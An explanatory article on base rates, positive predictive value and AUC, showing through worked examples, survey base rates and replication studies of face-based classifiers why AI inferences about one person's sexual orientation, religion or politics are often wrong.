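# Base rates and false positives when AI infers one person's sexual orientation or beliefs

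## What a base rate does to a positive result

AI systems can guess almost any personal trait, including those people often keep private, such as sexual orientation, religious belief and political opinion. Some of these systems are classifiers, which researchers train on labelled examples to sort new people into groups from a photograph, a voice or a record of online activity. Others are general-purpose chatbots, which anyone can ask in ordinary words. The requester, the person who asks the system about someone else, may be a parent who wonders whether a son is gay, or an employer who wonders about an employee's religion or politics.

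The probability that a positive result is correct depends on how often the system makes each kind of mistake and on how common the trait is in the person's group. Even a very good accuracy figure is not enough to determine it. People who request these inferences can easily leave out how common the trait is, and when the trait is uncommon, that can make a result that is probably wrong look almost certain.

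The *base rate* is the share of a stated group that has the trait. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the trait whom the classifier flags as having it. *Specificity* is the share of people without the trait whom the classifier does not flag. A *false positive* is a person without the trait whom the classifier flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the trait whom the classifier flags, which equals one minus the specificity. Many classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the classifier flags a person. A higher threshold generally produces fewer false positives but misses more people who have the trait.

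The parent needs a different number, the *positive predictive value* (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the trait. Sensitivity is the share of gay people who are flagged, but the parent already has the flag and wants to know the orientation. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, make the same distinction for medicine, where sensitivity and specificity describe how a disease predicts a test result, but the doctor needs to infer the disease from the result.

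### Two statements that sound alike

A classifier can flag most gay people even when most of the people it flags are not gay. Its sensitivity is the share of gay people it flags, while its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are gay.

Lowe (2015), in *The science of stereotyping*, quotes an example from William Cox, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in which every gay man wears a pink shirt all the time and so does one straight man in ten. As a test for being gay, the shirt has perfect sensitivity because every gay man wears one. Cox puts gay people at 5 percent of the population or less. At 5 percent, a group of 1,000 men would include 50 gay men, all in pink shirts, and 950 straight men, 95 of them in pink shirts. Inferring from a pink shirt that a man is gay would therefore be wrong about two times in three.

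Trained professionals have made this mistake too. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) reports that Meehl and Rosen, in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), observed that other psychologists tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy.

### The sum, in people and in symbols

In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) assume that 4 percent of adults in the United States identify as gay and, for simplicity, that everybody is either gay or straight. To illustrate the effect of good error rates, they then use a hypothetical classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, which they say would be impressive in many settings.

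Take 1,000 adults, of whom 40 are gay and 960 are straight. The classifier flags 36 of the 40 gay people and misses 4. It also flags a tenth of the straight people, which is 96, and does not flag the other 864. It therefore flags 132 people, or 13.2 percent of the group. Only 36 of those 132 are gay, so a requester who believed every flag would be right about 27 percent of the people flagged.

The classifier mislabels one in ten gay people and one in ten straight people. But there are 24 straight people for every gay person, so the straight people it labels gay outnumber the gay people it labels correctly.

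The share of people a system flags also allows a rough check that doesn't require error rates. If a system flags about 13.2 percent of people and only 4 percent have the trait, at most about 30 percent of its flags can be right, even if it misses nobody. A system that flags more than twice as many people as have the trait must be wrong about most of the people it flags.

To do the sum for any group and any classifier, write *p* for the base rate, *a* for sensitivity and *b* for specificity. People who have the trait and get a flag make up a share *pa* of the group. People who lack the trait make up 1 − *p*, and the classifier flags a share 1 − *b* of them, so the false positives are (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) of the group. The positive predictive value is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

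PPV = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*))

With the figures from Gelman and colleagues, this is (0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.036 / 0.132 = 0.27.

The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and is standard in medicine. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, apply it to a liver scan. In the study they used, three quarters of the patients had an abnormal liver, and 88 percent of the positive scans were correct. They calculate that if the same test were used in a clinic where only a quarter of patients had an abnormality, 45 percent of positive scans would be correct.

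The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats this as sound for practical purposes, but acknowledges that features of a study and its population can make the two figures vary with the base rate. The calculation doesn't show whether those figures hold for a particular son or employee.

### Odds and the break-even point

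Odds make the sum quick enough to do on paper. The odds of a trait are the probability that a person has it divided by the probability that the person does not, so a base rate of 4 percent means odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The *likelihood ratio* is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which means that a flag is nine times as common among gay people as among straight people. Then:

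odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the example, the odds after a flag are 1/24 × 9 = 0.375. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so it is 0.375 / 1.375, or 27 percent, as before.

Deeks and Altman report that clinicians in most circumstances regard a likelihood ratio above 10 as strong evidence for a diagnosis. The flag's ratio of 9 is just below that. The flag raises the probability that the son is gay almost sevenfold, from 4 percent to 27 percent, but he is still probably straight. Altman and Bland note that a high likelihood ratio may show that a test is useful without making a positive result a good sign that the condition is present.

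A flag is more likely right than wrong when the odds after it are greater than 1. For that to happen, the odds beforehand must be greater than 1 divided by the likelihood ratio, which rearranges into a rule about the base rate:

base rate > 1 / (1 + likelihood ratio)

With a likelihood ratio of 9, half of a classifier's flags are correct when the base rate is 10 percent. Gelman and colleagues instead start from the base rate and work out how accurate the classifier must be. If 4 percent of people are gay, even a classifier that caught every one of them would have to classify roughly 96 percent of straight people correctly before more than half its flags were correct.

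Being right more than half the time is a low bar for telling a parent something about a child. For nine flags in ten to be right at the same base rate, the likelihood ratio would have to be 216. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity could reach that only by flagging about 4 in every 1,000 straight people, whereas the one in the example flags 100.

### Why raw accuracy is a poor guide

News reports and product pages tend to give one accuracy figure, the share of all answers, yes or no, that are correct. Vrieze (2016) calculates it as sensitivity times the base rate plus specificity times one minus the base rate, in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, teaching slides on psychological testing. In the example, the classifier is right about 36 gay people and 864 straight people out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 90 percent.

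A system that ignores its input and calls everyone heterosexual is right about 960 people in 1,000, or 96 percent. That is six points higher than the classifier's accuracy, but the system identifies no gay people. When a trait is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the people who don't have it, so a system can score well by predicting that nobody has the trait.

This comparison is closely linked to the break-even rule. Compared with always answering "no", the classifier gains one correct answer for every true flag and loses one for every false flag. It therefore has higher raw accuracy exactly when more than half of its flags are correct.

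Vrieze shows this with figures from one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. At one threshold, the scale identified every case and correctly cleared 68 percent of non-cases. At a base rate of 45 percent, it classified 82 percent of people correctly, compared with 55 percent for always answering no. At a base rate of 16 percent, it classified 74 percent correctly, compared with 84 percent for always answering no. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always answering no for the same people.

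### When a positive answer is mostly right

Most flags are false when a low base rate combines with ordinary error rates, but this is not a general rule. In the table, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90 percent, and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | True flags per 1,000 people | False flags per 1,000 people | PPV | Accuracy of always answering no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
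| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99% |
| 4% | 36 | 96 | 27% | 96% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 25% | 225 | 75 | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50% |

The bottom row applies to an employer who asks about a political opinion that half the workforce shares. A positive result would be right nine times in ten, provided the classifier had those error rates for that workforce. The bottom row also describes a balanced test set, in which half the people have the trait regardless of how common it is in the population. A requester who applies the predictive value from such a test to a group with a 4 percent base rate will expect 90 percent of positive results to be correct, when only 27 percent will be.

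The drop is steeper with a less specific test. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a medical test with 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. Its positive results are right 82 percent of the time when half the population has the condition, but 19 percent of the time when one person in twenty does. Positive results are even less reliable when people judge sexual orientation from photographs, which they have done with 60 percent accuracy. The Conversation's *Debunking the gaydar myth* calculates that, in a population that is 95 percent straight, judges with that accuracy would wrongly call 38 straight people gay for every 3 gay people they correctly identified, so 93 percent of their positive judgements would be wrong.

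The threshold matters as much as the base rate. In Vrieze's example, where 16 percent of people are cases, a higher cutting score on the same scale raised the specificity from 68 to 81 percent and the positive predictive value from 38 to 50 percent, and it still missed no cases. Usually, though, a higher threshold misses more cases. Suppose the 90 percent classifier's threshold were raised until it flagged only 1 percent of straight people, and it then flagged only half of gay people. Among 1,000 adults at a 4 percent base rate, it would flag 20 of the 40 gay people and about 10 straight people, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

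Deeks and Altman give a similar medical example from real patients. Only 28 percent of patients with obstructive airway disease had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years or more, so a test based on that history would miss most cases. But just 1.4 percent of patients without the disease had smoked that much. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 20, which means that such a history raises a patient's probability of disease from 10 percent to 69 percent.

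Gelman and colleagues claim only that a high probability of being right in any particular case will be hard to achieve, not that partial classification is impossible. The difficulty depends on whom the requester counts as having the trait and what share of the relevant group they make up. The 4 percent in the paper's example is an assumption about American adults as a whole.

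## Deciding what is claimed and how common it is

The requester has to settle on an exact claim before looking for a base rate. "Is he gay?" could be about what the son calls himself, whom he is attracted to or whom he has had sex with, and each of these has its own base rate.

*Sexual orientation, UK* (Office for National Statistics, 2025) gives the official UK estimates. It uses sexual orientation as an umbrella term for identity, attraction and behaviour, but the survey question behind the estimates covers only identity. How a person identifies may change over time and doesn't necessarily match their attractions or behaviour.

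### What would make the answer true

A claim about identity is true if a man thinks of himself as gay, so he is the only authority on it. A claim about attraction is true if he is attracted to men, whatever he calls himself. A claim about behaviour is about what he has done, and it must specify a time period, because "has ever had sex with a man" and "did so in the past year" apply to different groups of people.

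Suppose a man is attracted to men, has never acted on it and considers himself straight. Flagging him is a true positive if the claim is about attraction, and a false positive if it is about identity or behaviour.

The base rate can differ greatly depending on whether the claim is about identity, behaviour or attraction. The demographer Gary Gates, who combined several surveys in 2011, estimated that 3.5 percent of American adults identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual (LGB), 8.2 percent had engaged in same-sex sexual behaviour and 11 percent felt some same-sex attraction. By these estimates, attraction was about three times as common as identity. The figures are too old to use as base rates now, because many more people identify as LGB.

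### Adults

Gallup interviewed over 13,000 American adults by telephone in 2025 for *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* It found that 86 percent identified as heterosexual, 9 percent identified as LGBTQ+ and 5 percent gave no answer. Of the LGBTQ+ group, more than half identified as bisexual, 17 percent as gay and 16 percent as lesbian, so gay and lesbian people were about 3 percent of all adults. The 4 percent that Gelman and colleagues assumed is therefore a little high for "gay or lesbian" and less than half the figure for "LGBTQ+".

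The UK figures are lower. The Office for National Statistics estimates that 2.1 percent of people aged 16 and over identified as gay or lesbian in 2024, and 1.6 percent as bisexual. Men were about twice as likely as women to identify as gay or lesbian (2.9 percent versus 1.4 percent).

Age makes a larger difference. In the 2025 Gallup interviews, 23 percent of adults under 30 identified as LGBTQ+, compared with 10 percent of those aged 30 to 49 and 3 percent or less of those aged 50 and over. Much of that difference comes from bisexual identity, so the full difference doesn't apply when a parent asks specifically whether a son is gay. Among UK men aged 16 to 24, 3.9 percent identified as gay, only one percentage point more than among men of all ages.

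### High school students

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, surveys students in grades 9 to 12 every two years through its Youth Risk Behavior Survey. Students answer anonymously. The 2023 results, which Brener, Mpofu and colleagues, in *Overview and Methods for the Youth Risk Behavior Surveillance System*, set out from 20,103 usable questionnaires, give very different base rates for the same students:

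| Claim about a student | Share of US high school students, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Has had sexual contact with the same sex only | 3.0% |
| Identifies as gay or lesbian | 4.0% |
| Has had any sexual contact with the same sex | 8.1% |
| Identifies as gay, lesbian or bisexual | 15.4% |
| Identifies as gay, lesbian, bisexual or some other way, or is questioning | 24.1% |

Another 2.5 percent said they did not know what the question was asking. More than half of students, 53.7 percent, had never had sexual contact with anyone, so a claim about behaviour would be false for them whatever their orientation. Among students who had, about 17.5 percent had had sexual contact with someone of the same sex.

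The hypothetical classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity needed a base rate of 10 percent for half its flags to be correct. Some claims in the table have base rates above 10 percent, and others fall below it. A requester who chooses the broader claim, with its base rate of 24.1 percent, will get a more reliable flag, but that flag can only support the claim that the student is something other than heterosexual or is unsure, not that the student is gay.

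The CDC ran the survey again in 2025, but its national report largely leaves out sexual behaviour and differences between groups of students, according to Education Week's *CDC's Latest Youth Behavior Report Offers a Narrower Look at Teen Health* (2026). The agency's website still has many of the underlying measures. Metro Weekly's *Fewer Younger Teens Identify as Lesbian, Gay, or Bisexual* (2026) reports that Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, analysed the new data and found that 7 percent of boys and 22 percent of girls identified as LGB. The share of all students was 11 percent in ninth grade, 14 percent in tenth and around 16 percent in eleventh and twelfth.

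Twenge's percentages exclude students who described themselves another way, were unsure or did not understand the question. Excluding those students from the 2023 figures raises the LGB share from 15.4 to 17.4 percent. The choice of category also affects the figure. For 2021, Twenge puts LGB identification among high school girls at about 27 percent, while *An Overlooked Explanation for Increasing Suicidality* (Cimpian and McQuillan, 2025) reports 34 percent from the same survey for a broader category, LGBQ.

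The base rate for a broad claim can also change while the rate for a narrower one stays about the same. Among ninth-grade girls, LGB identification fell from 30 percent in 2021 to 17 percent in 2025, and bisexual identification fell from 26 to 13 percent, according to Instinct Magazine's *LGBTQ+ Youth Identification Is Falling Among Younger Teens. But Why?*. Subtraction leaves about 4 percent who identified as lesbian in each year. A parent asking whether a ninth-grade daughter is lesbian would therefore use about the same base rate for both years, even though the rate for "LGB" almost halved.

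### Religion and politics

"Has she lost her faith?" is just as unclear. Losing her faith could mean that the daughter no longer counts herself a member of the religion, no longer believes what it teaches, or no longer attends services and prays. "Lost" also implies that she once had a faith, so the relevant group is people raised in the religion, not the whole population.

*U.S. Teens Take After Their Parents Religiously* (2020), a Pew Research Center survey, compared the answers of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 with those of a parent. About four in five teenagers with an evangelical Protestant or Catholic parent had the same affiliation as that parent, but only about half of all teenagers said they shared all of their parents' religious beliefs. Slightly over 40 percent of both teenagers and parents attended services at least monthly. The base rate is therefore about one in five for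 having a different affiliation from an evangelical Protestant or Catholic parent, and about one in two for disagreeing with a parent about some belief. Church attendance is weak evidence of either, since a teenager who lives at home may go because the family goes.

Base rates vary more widely across whole populations. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 46.2 percent of people described themselves as Christian, 37.2 percent said they had no religion, 6.5 percent were Muslim, 0.9 percent Sikh and 0.5 percent Jewish. The base rate for "Christian" is therefore about ninety times the base rate for "Jewish". In the United States, Pew's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24 found that 29 percent of adults had no religious affiliation but only 5 percent called themselves atheists, so treating "not religious" and "atheist" as the same claim makes the base rate wrong by a factor of almost six.

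Political identities are more common than most minority religions, but how common they are also depends on the wording. In Gallup's 2025 polling, about 27 percent of American adults called themselves Democrats, 27 percent Republicans and 45 percent independents. When Gallup included independents who leaned Democratic, the Democratic share rose to about 47 percent. An employer who asks whether an employee "is a Democrat" could reasonably mean either group.

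### One person belongs to many groups

Even a precise claim has no single base rate, because each person belongs to many groups with different rates. For example, a 24-year-old conservative woman in a rural area belongs to three groups covered by Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification in U.S. Rises to 9.3%*. Based on interviews from 2024, it reports LGBTQ+ identification rates of 31 percent for women aged 18 to 27, 7 percent for rural residents and 3 percent for conservatives.

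Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), and Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), proposed using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't always identify a single group. "Young rural women" and "young conservative women" are both narrower than "young women", and neither group contains the other. Surveys can also include too few people from narrow groups. Gallup interviewed more than 14,000 adults in 2024, of whom nearly 900 were LGBTQ+, and dividing them by age, sex, politics and type of place would leave very few in each group.

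The requester can't solve this by adjusting for each characteristic in turn, because the characteristics overlap. Gallup attributes the differences it found by income, marital status and religion to age. Unmarried adults are more likely to identify as LGBTQ+ because they tend to be younger, so starting with the rate for young adults and then raising it because the person is unmarried counts youth twice.

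Base rates can differ greatly or hardly at all between places. In 2024, 5.9 percent of Londoners identified as LGB, compared with 2.4 percent of people in Northern Ireland. The differences for religion can be much larger. About 40 percent of residents of Tower Hamlets, a London borough, were Muslim in the 2021 census, roughly six times the share in England and Wales. The national rate would be far too low for an employer there to start from, but the borough's rate may not fit the workforce either, since staff may commute from elsewhere.

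Local figures can also use a different definition. The Maine Integrated Youth Health Survey's *Health Among LGBTQ+ High School Students in Maine* (2026) reports that 25 percent of the state's students were LGBTQ+ in 2025. That figure includes transgender and questioning students, so comparing it with Twenge's national figures would not show that Maine has unusually many gay teenagers.

There is usually no survey of a particular congregation or office. A congregation that condemns homosexuality might have few gay members because they leave, or it might have as many as anywhere else, but they keep quiet. A requester who has to guess the base rate should say so. The requester's suspicion about the son or employee doesn't belong in the base rate, because it is evidence about the individual.

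### People who hide the trait or do not answer

A survey measures what people are willing to report. If none of the 5 percent who gave Gallup no answer were LGBTQ+, the rate among all adults would be 9 percent, and if all of them were, it would be 14 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't show where the true rate falls between them.

Some people answer sensitive survey questions untruthfully. Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Marzilli Ericson tested how many in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment Are Substantially Underestimated* (2017). They gave one group of online participants a list of harmless statements and asked how many were true, but not which ones. They then asked this group a sensitive question directly. Another group got the same list with the sensitive question added as a statement, so nobody could tell from a participant's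 total whether that statement was true. The difference between the two groups' average totals estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. If the average rises from 2.0 to 2.1, for example, the estimate is about 10 percent.

The hidden method raised reports of a non-heterosexual identity by 65 percent and reports of same-sex sexual experience by 59 percent, compared with direct questions. The participants were not a representative sample, so the result is more useful as evidence that people conceal this information than as a correction for other surveys. The difference appeared even though the direct questions were anonymous and online, where people have less reason to hide than on the telephone.

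False reports can also inflate the figure, especially for a rare trait. If one in every hundred students who are not gay picked "gay or lesbian" by mistake or as a joke, that would add almost one percentage point to the CDC's figure of 4.0 percent. Brener and colleagues say that the extent of underreporting and overreporting in the survey cannot be determined.

People who don't take part in a survey can also skew its estimate, but only if they differ from those who do. In 2023, 49.8 percent of the schools in the CDC's sample took part, and 71.0 percent of the students in those schools, for an overall response rate of 35.4 percent, the lowest in the survey's history. Among the students who took part, 4.0 percent identified as gay or lesbian. If the missing students were half as likely to do so, the rate for all students would be 0.354 × 4.0 + 0.646 × 2.0, or about 2.7 percent. If they were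 twice as likely, it would be about 6.6 percent.

Those differences are deliberately large. The CDC weights its results to make up for missing schools and students, and Brener and colleagues cite research in which surveys with lower response rates were not necessarily more biased. Most of the shortfall also came from whole schools not taking part, and their decisions probably had little to do with any one student's orientation. But schools that spend less per pupil were less likely to take part, and the survey leaves out homeschooled children, which matters to a religious family that homeschools.

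### Using a range

A requester should calculate with both a low and a high base rate instead of a single figure, because published percentages are less exact than they look. The Office for National Statistics' *Sexual orientation, UK* put the LGB share of people aged 16 to 24 at 10.4 percent in its edition for 2023 and 8.0 percent in the next. That one-year drop may reflect changes in the sample as much as changes among young people, and the agency cautions that low response rates have made its recent estimates less certain. Twenge also found an apparent decline in LGB identification among Americans aged 18 to 24, but it disappeared once the data for all of 2025 came in.

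If the claim is that an American boy in high school identifies as gay, a reasonable base rate is about 3 to 7 percent. The low end is close to the 3.2 percent of students of both sexes who identified as gay or lesbian in the CDC's 2021 survey, which Davis reported in the *Windy City Times*. The high end is Twenge's 2025 figure for boys, which is probably high because it includes bisexual boys. The high end also allows for concealment, because raising the 2023 figure of 4.0 percent by the 65 percent that Coffman and colleagues found would give 6.6 percent.

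The range of plausible base rates can be much wider for a belief. If an employer in Tower Hamlets wonders whether an employee is Muslim, the base rate could be anywhere from 6.5 percent to about 40 percent, depending on whether the workforce resembles the country or the borough. If a flag would probably be wrong at the low end and right at the high end, the employer can't draw a conclusion from it without knowing more about the workforce.

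## Reading accuracy figures from faces and voices

Once the requester has a base rate, they need to know how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake. The best-known study of faces and sexual orientation reports its results as an AUC, which can be mistaken for the percentage of people classified correctly.

*Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) used 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white American adults from a dating website. Half said they were gay and half said they were straight. The researchers left out bisexual people. Existing face-recognition software turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a statistical model learned which patterns in the numbers went with each group. The researchers then tested the model on photographs it had not learned from.

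With one photograph of each person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges who looked at photographs from the same collection scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

### What an AUC measures

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots a classifier's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man. Random scores would have an AUC of 0.5, and a classifier that ranked every gay man above every straight man would have an AUC of 1.

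An AUC of 0.81 means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the classifier picks the gay one 81 percent of the time. In this task, exactly one of the two men is always gay, which is a fact no parent has. The base rate is in effect 50 percent in every pair, so the AUC would be the same whether 1 percent or half of the population were gay.

In the 2022 version of their author note on the study, Kosinski and Wang ask readers to imagine 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Pairing each gay man with each of the 930 straight men makes 65,100 pairs. With an AUC of 0.91, the classifier ranks the gay man higher in about 59,200 of those pairs. It ranks the straight man higher in the other 5,900 or so, which is a mean of about 84 straight men ranked above each gay man. With an AUC of 0.81, the mean is about 177. Most gay men have fewer straight men above them than the mean, because gay men with low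 scores pull it up.

Even specialists report the AUC as if it were the share of people classified correctly. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, a critique of this kind of research, gives 81 and 71 percent as the classifier's "accuracy scores". Kosinski and Wang, answering a critic in their note, credit their best model with "an accuracy of 91%".

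### From AUC to error rates

An AUC summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't determine the sensitivity or specificity at any one of them. Two classifiers with the same AUC can make different mistakes at the threshold a requester uses. Calculating sensitivity or specificity from an AUC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

The usual assumption is that the scores of gay men and the scores of straight men each form a bell curve, that the two curves are equally wide, and that the curve for gay men sits further to the right. Write *d* for the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. Then:

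AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

If the threshold is halfway between the two averages, sensitivity and specificity are equal:

sensitivity = specificity = Φ(*d* / 2)

The AUC formula divides by √2 because the pair task compares two scores, and the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either score alone. Dividing by √2 gives a larger number than dividing by 2, so the AUC is higher than the corresponding accuracy when the two error rates are equal, unless the classifier is useless or perfect.

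An AUC of 0.81 corresponds to a *d* of about 1.24, which gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 73 percent each. An AUC of 0.91 corresponds to a *d* of about 1.90, which gives about 83 percent. The human judges' AUC of 0.61 for men gives 58 percent.

Among the same 1,000 men, a classifier with 73 percent sensitivity and specificity would flag 51 of the 70 gay men and about 249 of the 930 straight men, so about 17 percent of its flags would be correct. If using five photographs of each man raised both rates to about 83 percent, it would flag 58 gay men and about 159 straight men, and 27 percent of its flags would be correct.

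### The simulation of 1,000 men

The halfway threshold is only one choice. Kosinski and Wang use their 1,000 men to show what happens at stricter ones, for a classifier with an AUC of 0.91. They rank the men by score and count how many of the highest-scoring 100, 30 and 10 are gay. Their counts are enough to work out the error rates at each cut:

| Men flagged | Gay | Straight | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
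|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 67% | 5.7% | 12 | 47% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 33% | 0.75% | 44 | 77% |
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 13% | 0.11% | 120 | 90% |

For the top 100, for instance, the sensitivity is 47/70 and the false positive rate is 53/930.

The PPV for a whole list averages over large differences within it. Nine of the top 10 men are gay, compared with 14 of the 20 men ranked 11th to 30th (70 percent) and 24 of the 70 ranked 31st to 100th (34 percent). A man who only just makes the top 100 therefore has a lower chance of being gay than the 47 percent for the whole list. A requester who learns only that he "was flagged" can't tell whether he is near the top or the bottom.

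The authors chose a base rate of 7 percent. That is high for the share of men who identify as gay, which was 2.9 percent in the UK figures. With the same three score thresholds and a base rate of 3 percent, the PPVs would fall from 47, 77 and 90 percent to about 27, 57 and 79 percent.

### Whether a strict threshold solves the problem

Given these figures, a requester might decide to ignore all but the highest scores. Even at the lower base rate, a man who scored as high as the top 10 would probably be gay. With a strict enough threshold, then, such a classifier need not be wrong about most of the people it flags.

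But the classifier misses 61 of the 70 gay men. It leaves 990 men unflagged, and 6.2 percent of them are gay, compared with 7 percent of the whole group. A parent who gets no flag has learned almost nothing, but could easily take the result as reassurance.

A strict threshold also helps much less with one person than with a crowd. Someone who searches 1,000 men for a few likely cases will find them, because somebody always has the highest score. But a parent is asking about one son, and only one man in 100 in the simulation scores in the top 10. The strict threshold gives no answer for the other 99. If the parent lowers the threshold until the son is flagged, the 90 percent figure no longer applies to him, because many more of the men with scores near his are straight.

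The 90 percent PPV is based on only ten men. If one more of them had been straight, the PPV would have been 80 percent and the likelihood ratio would have dropped from 120 to 53. If we treat the ten as a random sample of all men with scores that high, the 95 percent confidence interval for the PPV runs from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. Stricter thresholds flag fewer people, which leaves fewer cases for estimating how often they are wrong.

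Kosinski and Wang agree that calling every man straight would be right 93 percent of the time, but they defend the classifier by arguing that raw accuracy is a poor measure when a trait is uncommon. Their example is a disease that affects one person in 100 and a test that is 99 percent accurate. Calling everyone healthy would be just as accurate, but about half of the people who test positive have the disease, so the test identifies a group in which the disease is 50 times as common as usual.

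By that standard, the face classifier does well. A random selection of 100 of the men would include 7 gay men on average, while the 100 ranked highest by the classifier included 47, nearly seven times as many. The improvement over random selection was elevenfold for the top 30 and thirteenfold for the top 10. Even a perfect classifier would have included 30 straight men in a list of 100, because the group contained only 70 gay men.

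They are right about raw accuracy, and their simulation shows why. At the top-100 cut, the classifier is right about 924 men in 1,000, slightly worse than the 930 it would get right by always answering no. At the top-30 cut, it is right about 946, slightly better than always answering no. Neither figure measures how much the ranking has concentrated the gay men at the top.

They are also right that this is a threat to privacy. Police in a country that punishes homosexuality would have to investigate about 670 men at random to find 47 who were gay. With the classifier, the police would need to investigate only 100, and they might not care that 53 of those were straight. But a parent wants to know about one man, and even after a sevenfold gain on a base rate of 7 percent, a man in the top 100 is still slightly more likely to be straight than gay. The size of the gain shows how useful a list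 is for searching a population, but the PPV is the figure to use when judging whether the list is right about one person on it.

### Whether other researchers got the same result

Two researchers have each repeated the study with new photographs. Both found that a classifier could do better than chance, but their accuracy figures differ from the original ones and from each other.

Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, a master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, used 20,910 photographs from dating websites, of people from many countries. With one photograph, the AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, whereas Wang and Kosinski's classifier did better with men. Leuner suggests that transgender women among the straight women in the sample may partly explain this. The results also call for caution because the classifier may have learned partly to tell the websites apart. Leuner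 retrieved most of the gay people's photographs from sites only for gay people and all of the straight people's from a general site.

Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the original study, followed its procedure closely in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). The paper is also the first chapter of his dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022). He filtered 76,181 profiles from an American dating website down to 5,124 men and 10,340 women, half of them gay. When he averaged the scores from all of each person's photographs, a mean of about two per person, the AUC was 0.66 for men and 0.70 for women. For people with five photographs, it was 0.80 for men (95 percent confidence interval 0.74 to 0.86) and 0.73 for women. He thinks a smaller sample or a different website may account for the lower AUCs.

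In the table, the percentages in brackets are the sensitivity and specificity that each AUC implies under the bell-curve assumption.

| Study | Photographs per person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | 1 | 0.81 (73%) | 0.71 (65%) |
| Wang and Kosinski | 5 | 0.91 (83%) | 0.83 (75%) |
| Leuner | 1 | 0.68 (63%) | 0.77 (70%) |
| Leuner | 3 | 0.78 (71%) | 0.88 (80%) |
| Dawei Wang | All available | 0.66 (62%) | 0.70 (65%) |
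| Dawei Wang | 5 | 0.80 (72%) | 0.73 (67%) |

The percentages for Leuner are the least certain. Leuner describes calculating the AUC from yes-or-no labels at a single threshold. If that description is accurate, 0.68 is already the average of sensitivity and specificity and needs no conversion.

Dawei Wang also reports the share of people his classifier labelled correctly, so the conversion can be checked against it. His AUCs of 0.66 for men and 0.70 for women imply that the classifier would label 62 percent of men and 65 percent of women correctly. The reported figures are 61 and 65 percent. The match is just as close for people with five photographs, so the bell-curve assumption seems safe enough at the halfway threshold.

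In the same results, 61 percent of the men the classifier labelled gay were gay. That figure comes from a balanced sample and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. At that ratio, in a group where 7 percent of men are gay, about 11 percent of the men labelled gay would be gay.

A lower AUC damages the strict threshold most of all. Under the bell-curve assumption, the 1,000 men in the simulation would divide up roughly as follows:

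| AUC for men | Gay men in top 100 | Gay men in top 30 | Gay men in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (Kosinski and Wang's own counts) | 47 | 23 | 9 |
| 0.81 | 30 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.66 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.50 (chance) | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Bell curves are least reliable at the extremes, so the last column is only a rough guide. For an AUC of 0.91, though, the same method gives 44, 22 and 9, which is close to the authors' counts. Their figure of nine in ten assumes five photographs of each man. It falls to about six in ten with one photograph, and to about two in ten with the AUC that Dawei Wang found.

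*Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a blog post by Gelman, relays a reanalysis by anonymous psychologists who also dispute the original data. Wang and Kosinski had removed some people at random to balance their sample, leaving 3,947 gay men. The psychologists repeated that step 5 million times on the data the pair had shared, as it stood in 2022, and never got fewer than 3,994 gay men. When they shuffled a later version and retrained the classifier, every AUC was below 0.57.

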